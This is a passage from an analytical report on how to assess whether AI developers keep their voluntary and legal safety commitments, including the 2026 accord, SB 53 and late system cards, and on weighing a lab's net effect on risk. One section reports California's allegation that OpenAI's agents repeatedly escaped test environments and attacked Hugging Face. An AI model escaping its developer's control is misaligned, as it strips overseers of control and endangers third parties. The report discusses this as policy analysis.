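The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17% in one place and 23% in another, because their text lists Palantir among the companies with no points while their table gives it full marks. A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence, and the companies had promised to report publicly under only one of the eight commitments.

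Companies sometimes read the commitments more generously than the researchers did. Meta said it had fulfilled the commitment on information sharing by publishing details of its models' abilities and limits, but the researchers gave credit only for information that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited its rewards for finding security flaws, but got no point because it hadn't said they covered its AI systems. The researchers were more lenient in other cases. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

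They recommend that future commitments require each company to publish what it did to carry them out, perhaps after six months. Anthropic already has a page that lists its voluntary commitments and what it has done on each. The page saves an assessor a lot of searching and makes omissions easier to see, though it doesn't prove that the actions were adequate.

### The Seoul deadline

The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024 promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. This promise is unusually easy to check because it specifies a document and a deadline.

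At least ten of the original sixteen signatories met the deadline: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. Mistral and Z.ai didn't, and the Future of Life Institute was still asking both for a full framework in July 2026.

xAI's framework was only a draft. The company said it would publish a revised version within three months, but took about six. An assessor could reasonably score the Seoul promise as kept and the promise to revise as kept late.

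The three leading labs already had frameworks by then, so this part of the commitments required nothing new of them. They deserve credit for publishing early, but no extra credit for promising what they had already done.

Meeting the deadline also doesn't show that a framework is good. Cohere and Anthropic both met it, though Cohere's framework scored lowest of the twelve that Stelling and colleagues graded, at 8%, and Anthropic's scored highest. The other Seoul promises, such as setting thresholds for unacceptable risk and explaining how to stay below them, matter more, but vague frameworks make it hard to tell whether a company has kept them.

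### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. They were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which later announcements list under its owner, SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection:

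- controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that also checks them
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The accord creates no legal duties, though President Trump called it morally binding. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed to those in the first two columns below. The other two columns give possible ways for an assessor to check each promise and for a company to keep it while changing very little.

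| Deadline | Promise | Evidence to ask for | Easiest way to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Who leads it, whom they report to, and what is new | Rename an existing team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor | The auditor's name, the contract date and what the audit covers | Sign a contract for a narrow audit |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for safety controls | The published plan | Publish a plan with distant dates |
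| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | The standards themselves | Set standards the company already meets |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | The date and who attended | Try to hold one and fail |

None of these deadlines had passed by early December 2026, so the right score for all six companies is "not yet due". The board meeting will be hard to score even in February, because a company that only promised to "aim" for a meeting can miss the date without breaking its promise.

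The wording on auditors also changed. The September accord called for auditors to assess whether the controls were working. The December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, says the companies will "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". An auditor could monitor a finished model without examining the controls used in training. Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could keep its promise on 31 December and still have no audit a year later.

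OpenAI already has outside evaluators working inside the company. An assessor should decide now, before OpenAI claims that this counts as hiring an auditor, whether it does. It probably should count if the evaluators can examine the company's controls, but not if they study only a few selected models. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the auditors. The question is fair, though Desai runs a company that sells such audits and so has an interest in strict rules about who may do them.

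### Late and missing system cards

In 2025 three releases led to disputes about whether a developer had published its safety results when it should have.

| Model | Released | Safety document | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | March 2025 | Short model card about three weeks later | The release was experimental |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | No system card | It wasn't a frontier model |
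| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | Model card about six weeks later | An adviser said xAI had tested for dangerous abilities |

Google's defence is weak, because it had made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public and the White House commitments make no exception for releases that a company calls experimental. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises. Google replied that it was fulfilling them and that the model had gone through rigorous safety checks, including by outside testers. Those checks may well have happened, but the main complaint was that the public couldn't see the results when the model came out. Since the commitments set no date for a report, it is fairer to score the promise as kept late than as broken.

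OpenAI's defence depends on the meaning of "current" in the version of the White House text it signed. That version applies to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier" and gives GPT-4 as an example of that frontier. If "current" means July 2023, the text covers GPT-4.1, which was better than GPT-4. If it means the day of release, OpenAI was right, because stronger models were already available, including its own. The second reading seems more natural, but it would let a company release its most widely used model without a report as long as it had a stronger one on sale. An assessor should score this case as unclear and explain why.

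xAI hadn't signed the White House commitments, so an assessor can't mark it down for breaking them. It had signed the Seoul commitments, which call for public transparency about how companies carry them out. The adviser's assurance doesn't meet that standard, because outsiders couldn't see which tests xAI had run or how Grok 4 had done. The later model card partly repaired this, but people had by then been using the model for six weeks.

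### What companies say about their own frameworks

For its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asked companies how far they had carried out their safety frameworks. Google DeepMind answered "fully", Anthropic and Meta "substantially", and OpenAI "in progress".

This does not reliably rank the companies, because "substantially" could mean 60% or 95%, and companies may count differently. For example, if a safeguard is needed only for a future, more dangerous model, one company might count it as carried out because no model has required it yet, while another might count it as unfinished. Much of the evidence is also private, including security arrangements and the minutes of the committees that approve releases.

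The answers also refer to different frameworks. Google DeepMind's framework had the lowest SaferAI score of these four companies. The scores are for 2025 versions, which the companies have since revised, but fully carrying out a modest framework may still involve less work than carrying out half of a demanding one. OpenAI's answer could also be the most candid of the four.

The institute could get a more useful answer by asking each company to list every commitment in its framework, mark each one as done, partly done or not yet needed, and name one piece of evidence for it. Some of the evidence would have to stay private, but an outside auditor could check a random sample.

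### Why ambition and compliance need separate scores

Suppose Firm A makes ten promises about safety and keeps seven, while Firm B makes two and keeps both. A table of compliance rates would rank Firm B first, with 100% to Firm A's 70%, even though Firm A kept more than three times as many promises.

An assessor can avoid this by drawing up one list of worthwhile practices for all companies and counting how many each company has promised. If the list contains 12 practices, including all ten of Firm A's promises and both of Firm B's, the result is:

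| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Ambition: practices promised, out of 12 | 83% | 17% |
| Compliance: promises kept | 70% | 100% |
| Practices promised and carried out, out of 12 | 58% | 17% |

The last row alone wouldn't be enough, because it doesn't show Firm A's three broken promises. A government may have decided not to regulate because of one of those promises, or an employee may have joined the company because of another. Compliance is the main guide to how far to trust a company's next announcement. Ambition is more useful for judging how much the company is trying to do, though the 12 practices won't be equally important, and Firm B's two could be the hardest.

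Wang and colleagues mostly avoid the problem because all 16 companies signed nearly the same text. The problem arises whenever an assessor compares companies on promises they wrote themselves, such as those in their safety frameworks.

### When promises become law

Governments have started to turn some of these promises into legal duties. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect at the start of 2026. New York's RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice.

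| Law | Main duties on disclosure | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new frontier model; report serious incidents to the state | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Give the EU's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model that could pose systemic risks | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

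SB 53 requires a developer to publish its report no later than the model's release, which would have settled some of the arguments over system cards. It also bans the largest developers from making materially false statements about whether they follow their frameworks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. An untrue answer such as "fully" could therefore have legal consequences. The European code gives outsiders less information, because the full documents go to the AI Office rather than the public.

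Companies still write most of their own rules under SB 53. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, told Fortune that "it's totally up to them to choose what the rules are". As with Firm B, a company that promises little has few promises to break, though breaking one can now lead to a fine. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is also still unclear what would count as a violation.

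The first prominent test concerns OpenAI, which published the framework that SB 53 requires in May 2026. In it, the company said it would give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project alleges at least three violations. The system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September contained no tiers.

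OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It had tested the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach, and had given Astra that framework's highest rating for cyber risk. That is a decent answer for cyberattacks, where OpenAI published a more alarming result than a tier number would have been, but not for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the framework doesn't assess. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, but it hasn't shown publicly that it did what its own document promised.

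The accusation had not led to a public finding or fine by early December. Even if the state proved all three violations, it could collect at most $3 million, which would hardly affect a company of OpenAI's size. The harm to the company's reputation would probably matter more.

Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, mainly over the attack on Hugging Face. The heading of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight, while missing or ignoring signs that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that the company broke its own internal policies.

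No court has ruled on these claims yet. If California wins, a company could be liable for a reassuring statement about its safeguards even where no safety law required one. The case may also produce evidence that an outside audit of promises could not get. According to the complaint, OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but has refused to give details of all the incidents it knows about.

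## Weighing a lab's safety work against the risks it adds

A lab could test every model on time, keep all its promises and still leave the world in more danger than if the lab had never existed. Suppose its safety researchers slightly lower the chance of a catastrophe, while the rest of the company causes very powerful AI to arrive a year sooner. Governments and outside researchers would then have a year less to prepare, which could easily add more risk than the safety researchers removed.

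An assessor has to compare a lab's safety work and the risks it adds with what would have happened without the lab. The difference is the lab's counterfactual contribution. The lab gets little credit for a discovery that a university would have made a month later, and little blame for an ability that a competitor's model would have had by then.

This question is different for most nonprofits and universities because they don't train frontier models. A poor evaluation by METR could give false reassurance, but it wouldn't make AI more powerful. But universities did much of the research behind modern AI. In Bengio (2026), *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, admits that his own work helped create the present danger. LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in Montreal, plans to build AI that is safe by design, and Canada and Germany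 have committed more than $200 million to it. If LawZero ever trained models near the frontier, an assessor would have to weigh its safety work against the risks it added, as with Anthropic.

### The argument for building frontier models

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the labs' research argument for building large models. Some of the most serious problems may appear only in models with nearly human abilities, and some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers also need to know how a method's effects change as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, somebody will have to produce convincing evidence of the danger, and will probably need a large model to do so. Anthropic adds that an organisation also has to know how to put research results into real systems quickly.

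Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in his November 2026 essay that a careful company can improve the whole industry by publishing its safety methods, telling the public about risks and attracting good staff, so that competitors have to match it. He calls this a "race to the top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and he says those companies almost always become much more interested in that practice.

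The argument has four premises:

1. Important safety research needs frontier models.
2. Safety-minded people have to run a company that builds them.
3. A careful leader makes other companies more careful.
4. These gains outweigh the harm from speeding up AI.

### Whether safety researchers need their own lab

Some safety research, such as experiments on unfinished versions of a model, clearly needs frontier models, but a good deal doesn't, including theory and most of the automated research that Chen and colleagues ran on small open-weight models.

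Safety researchers may also need ever stronger models less than they once did. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) compares studying the alignment of 2023's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If Amodei is right, researchers already have plenty to study, so their needs are a poor reason to hurry the next model. He wants to slow down so that safety work can catch up.

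The research argument also requires a company only to be near the frontier, not to lead it. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research before releasing it. In 2023, Anthropic said it had begun to release Claude now that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. By October 2026, Amodei was describing a lead of several months. The case for such a lead depends on the race to the top, which Amodei says in a footnote still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading.

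Safety researchers may not need to work for a developer. Embedded evaluators now study private models at companies that don't employ them. But they need those companies' consent, and they can't decide how to train the next model. These limits are a decent argument for having safety-minded people inside every lab, but a weaker argument for founding another lab.

### How safety frameworks spread

The best evidence for the race to the top is the spread of safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and eleven other companies had followed by late 2025. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones "within a few months", though Google DeepMind's came eight months after Anthropic's. Many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, according to Williams and Freund.

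Imitation probably explains the leading labs' frameworks better than it explains the other companies'. OpenAI published its framework in 2023, so it can't have been responding to the Seoul summit of May 2024. Of the nine companies that followed the three leading labs, at least seven published by the deadline they had accepted in Seoul. The summit is the obvious cause for those seven, although governments might not have asked for such documents if no company had already written one.

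Expected laws probably mattered less at first. California's SB 53 took effect only in January 2026, after all twelve companies had published, though some may have anticipated it or the European rules. Anthropic deserves a good part of the credit for showing that a company could publish such a framework, but governments did more to get so many companies to publish one.

Publishing a framework also takes little effort. SaferAI's scores for the twelve ranged from 8% to 34%, so most companies adopted the type of document without matching the leaders' commitments. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons are a better example, because Anthropic says some other companies have built similar ones. Filters cost money and sometimes annoy customers, so a company is less likely to adopt them for show. But Anthropic doesn't name the companies, and an assessor would need to find out when and why each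 one built its filters.

The most lasting effect may be on the law, because a company can't drop a legal duty when competition gets harder. California, New York and the European Union now have rules on safety frameworks. Anthropic says the voluntary frameworks helped shape these rules, as do Williams and Freund.

### Whether weaker rules spread too

An assessor who credits Anthropic with the spread of safety frameworks should judge its role in their later loosening by the same standard. Anthropic broadened its exception for careless competitors in October 2024, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI added comparable conditions in February and April 2025, respectively.

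This order is consistent with the companies copying each other. But they might have made the changes independently, since they were under the same commercial pressure. Goldman (2026), in *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem*, blames that pressure for weaker safety policies at both Anthropic and OpenAI. The dates alone can't settle this, but drafts, internal messages or interviews with the people who wrote the clauses could.

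Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use Anthropic's February 2026 revision as an excuse to weaken their own policies. The changes at OpenAI and Google DeepMind came about a year earlier, so they can't be examples of this. Stelling and colleagues see a related danger in frameworks that measure risk relative to competitors, because all the companies' standards could then fall together. If one company relaxes a rule because a rival is careless, a third may then relax its own because both of the others are lax.

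Companies can also move together towards caution. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the four biggest labs all endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours on 12 September 2026. Amodei's essay on pacing, published that day, may have influenced the other labs, but so may the attack on Hugging Face and the petition from AI workers. Labs also give up nothing by endorsing a slower pace until one of them slows down.

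### Speeding up the race

Critics think gains like these are small compared with the harm of racing. Bengio argues that the companies' safety efforts aren't slowing the race enough, partly because those efforts sometimes conflict with releasing the next model. The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, accused them of "gambling with our lives" when he left the industry. Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, blames the companies for the race. According to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, he told Axios that they stalled regulation for years and now use the resulting competition as an excuse.

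Amodei concedes part of this, writing that "being ahead also accelerates the field". His defence is that Anthropic has repeatedly given up money or part of its lead for safety. *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* (Constantin, 2026) describes his October 2026 reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, in which he listed nine such decisions. One was the restricted release of Mythos. Anthropic had models of that class by February, four months before it made one generally available, and Amodei thinks the company probably lost a large part of a several-month lead by waiting.

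The delay probably reduced risk, because the partners who had access to Mythos could use it for cyber defence in the meantime. But by October, Anthropic was saying that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. One company's restraint gains a few months at most if its competitors keep going, and less if its own progress has spurred them on.

The labs mainly reply that others would build the technology anyway, with less care. In both essays Amodei adds that stopping could leave authoritarian states ahead, and that people would lose great benefits in medicine and elsewhere. Bengio rejects the argument about who builds it first because he thinks no country or company is ready to build such AI safely.

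Much of this disagreement depends on how hard it is to make AI safe. If good safety methods exist or can be found soon, it matters a great deal whether a careful or a careless company leads. If no method can control very advanced AI, a careful company may only bring disaster sooner. Anthropic accepted in 2023 that this pessimistic case was possible, and said its job would then be to prove the danger and warn others. Amodei now says the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Neither statement specifies what evidence would be enough to reach that conclusion.

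### Research that serves both safety and sales

Reinforcement learning from human feedback shows how hard it can be to tell whether research reduces risk or adds to it. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017, partly because nobody can write exact rules for many things people want from AI. OpenAI later found that people preferred the answers of a small language model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. It then used the method in ChatGPT, whose success brought a lot of money and competition into the field.

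Critics conclude that safety researchers supplied a missing part of the product that sped up the race. Anthropic maintains that the work really was safety research, for three reasons:

- Later safety methods depended on it, including Constitutional AI, in which a model learns partly from AI feedback based on written principles.
- More honest models that accept correction can help with alignment research.
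- Developers may invest more in safety if it also makes their models more valuable.

The argument about later methods is convincing. The argument about investment is strong when applied to safety work that customers will pay for, but much weaker for research on, say, whether a model is hiding its abilities.

Companies had a strong commercial reason to make models follow instructions, so they would probably have found a method similar to the safety researchers' within a few years. An assessor who accepts this argument has to reduce both the blame those researchers get for the race that followed ChatGPT and the credit they get for the method.

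Anthropic separates "alignment capabilities", meaning new ways to train models to behave well, from "alignment science", meaning research into whether they do. Much of the research with commercial value belongs to alignment capabilities. An assessor could count that work as both a gain and a harm, and count most interpretability and red-teaming as a gain. Unlike safetywashing, in which ordinary progress gets credit as safety work, alignment capabilities research may have a real safety benefit, though it also boosts capabilities.

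### Lobbying

A law binds every company, so lobbying can do more good or harm than years of research. Amodei's nine decisions include Anthropic's part in SB 53. OpenAI is backing the FRONTIER Act, a federal AI safety bill, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Critics point instead to a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had shown to congressional offices and that Politico obtained in October 2026.

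Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a draft bill that would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The bill would also override some state AI laws. Registered outside evaluators would assess the labs, and the labs could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

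Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls Anthropic's draft AI bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is now. Anthropic replied that the draft turned the policies it had been advocating since June into legal text. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, added that the draft didn't include everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answers that a company that circulates a bill is asking for what is in it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic said it would revise the draft.

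The critics seem right about the threshold. Requiring imminent danger suits a model that is about to cause harm, but not one whose dangerous uses people might discover months after release. Still, the draft has probably done little damage so far, since Congress hasn't passed it. Its likely effect depends on what Congress would do otherwise. Anthropic's version would be a loss if it replaced the FRONTIER Act. If there would otherwise be no federal law, its registered evaluators would be a gain, but an assessor would have to weigh them against the state laws the bill would override and its new limits on blocking a model.

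Support for strict rules can serve a company's interests too. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, points out that the big American labs are raising the alarm while cheaper open-weight models from China take business from them. The warnings may still be true, but this is a reason to judge a bill by its text rather than by its supporters.

### Where the researchers would have worked otherwise

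A reputation for safety helps a lab hire, which is central to the race to the top, but it can also bring in people who make models more capable. Huxiu's *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026), a Chinese account of New York Magazine's interviews with eight former lab employees, suggests that some had joined because they knew AI was dangerous. Coxon, for example, did capabilities research. He moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in May 2026 and left four months later.

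Labs hire some of their staff away from universities. Chandar and Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, warn that society may lose the expertise it needs to govern what the labs build. They also give a good reason to join a lab: for each day the median OpenAI researcher works, AI agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work, and staff can use models months before the public. The same person might therefore get much more done inside a lab, though some of that work could help build the next model.

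How much the world gains when a researcher joins a lab depends on what they would have done otherwise. Tiku (2026) describes two cases in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*. Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety division just after winning the top prize in his subject. If he would otherwise have stayed in pure mathematics, safety has gained a researcher. Anton Korinek, who joined Anthropic from the University of Virginia, had already published on the economics of advanced AI. Anthropic can offer him better data and more computing power, but the public lost some independent expertise when he joined.

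Both men are on leave from their universities, so these moves may be temporary. But the prospect of a lab job could affect even people who never take one. Stephen Casper of Harvard told Tiku that just knowing the companies are hiring can narrow what academics study and recommend. Brad Carson, who chairs a political fund backed by Anthropic, said former academics had sent him papers that their new employers wouldn't let them publish. He wouldn't name the companies, so outsiders can't check how common this is.

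People also move the other way. Alex Turner explains in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that he had fought the company's Pentagon deal from the inside. Huxiu reports that former lab employees have founded independent auditors such as AVERI, and that companies may make departing staff choose between keeping shares they have earned and being free to criticise. There seems to be no field-wide count of moves in each direction, and a few famous cases can't replace one.

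An assessor could roughly estimate how much safety research a lab adds by looking up where its safety staff worked before. Suppose 60 of its 100 safety staff would have done comparable research elsewhere, and each of the 100 gets 1.5 times as much done at the lab. The lab then produces as much as 150 outside researchers would. Without it, the field would still have had the work of 60, so the lab adds the equivalent of 90. If working at the lab made nobody more productive, it would add only 40. Either figure would be higher if universities and nonprofits couldn't have afforded to employ all 60.

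### Stating a net judgement

An assessor can start by listing the main effects and separating what people have observed from what they have to assume.

| Effect | Likely direction | Observed | Assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Less risk | Papers, and some methods in use | How much others would have done anyway |
| Example to competitors | Less risk, but loosening may spread too | Twelve frameworks and the dates of later changes | Who copied whom, and whether behaviour changed |
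| Capabilities and competition | More risk | Release dates and model performance | How much later AI would have advanced without the lab |
| Research with commercial value | Both | Use in products | How soon companies would have found it themselves |
| Lobbying | Either | Bills, drafts and public statements | What lawmakers would have passed otherwise |
| Hiring | Either | Individual moves | What the same people would have done elsewhere |

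Most of the entries that decide the result are in the last column, so adding up scores for the six rows would give a number that looks much more reliable than it is. A better approach is to try a simple calculation with openly invented figures and see which assumption changes the answer.

Suppose a lab's safety work lowers the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point, but each month by which the lab speeds up the arrival of dangerous AI raises that chance by 0.2 points, because everyone has less time to prepare.

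| Share of the safety work that others wouldn't have done | Gain | Months of acceleration that cancel it |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.0 point | 5 |
| Half | 0.5 points | 2.5 |
| One fifth | 0.2 points | 1 |

A lab that brings AI forward by three months does more good than harm only in the top row of the three. But if each lost month adds only 0.05 points, the lab does more good than harm in all three rows.

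The size of the leading lab's lead gives a first estimate of how many months it has sped up AI development. If Anthropic were several months ahead and then disappeared, the next company would reach the same point several months later. The real acceleration is larger if Anthropic's success made its competitors hurry, and smaller if its staff would otherwise have worked for them. There is no similar way to estimate the harm from losing a month, which depends on how hard it is to make AI safe and whether anyone would use the extra time well. Bengio and Amodei could agree on every observed fact in the table and still reach opposite verdicts if they made different assumptions about that harm, so an assessor should state this assumption next to any verdict.
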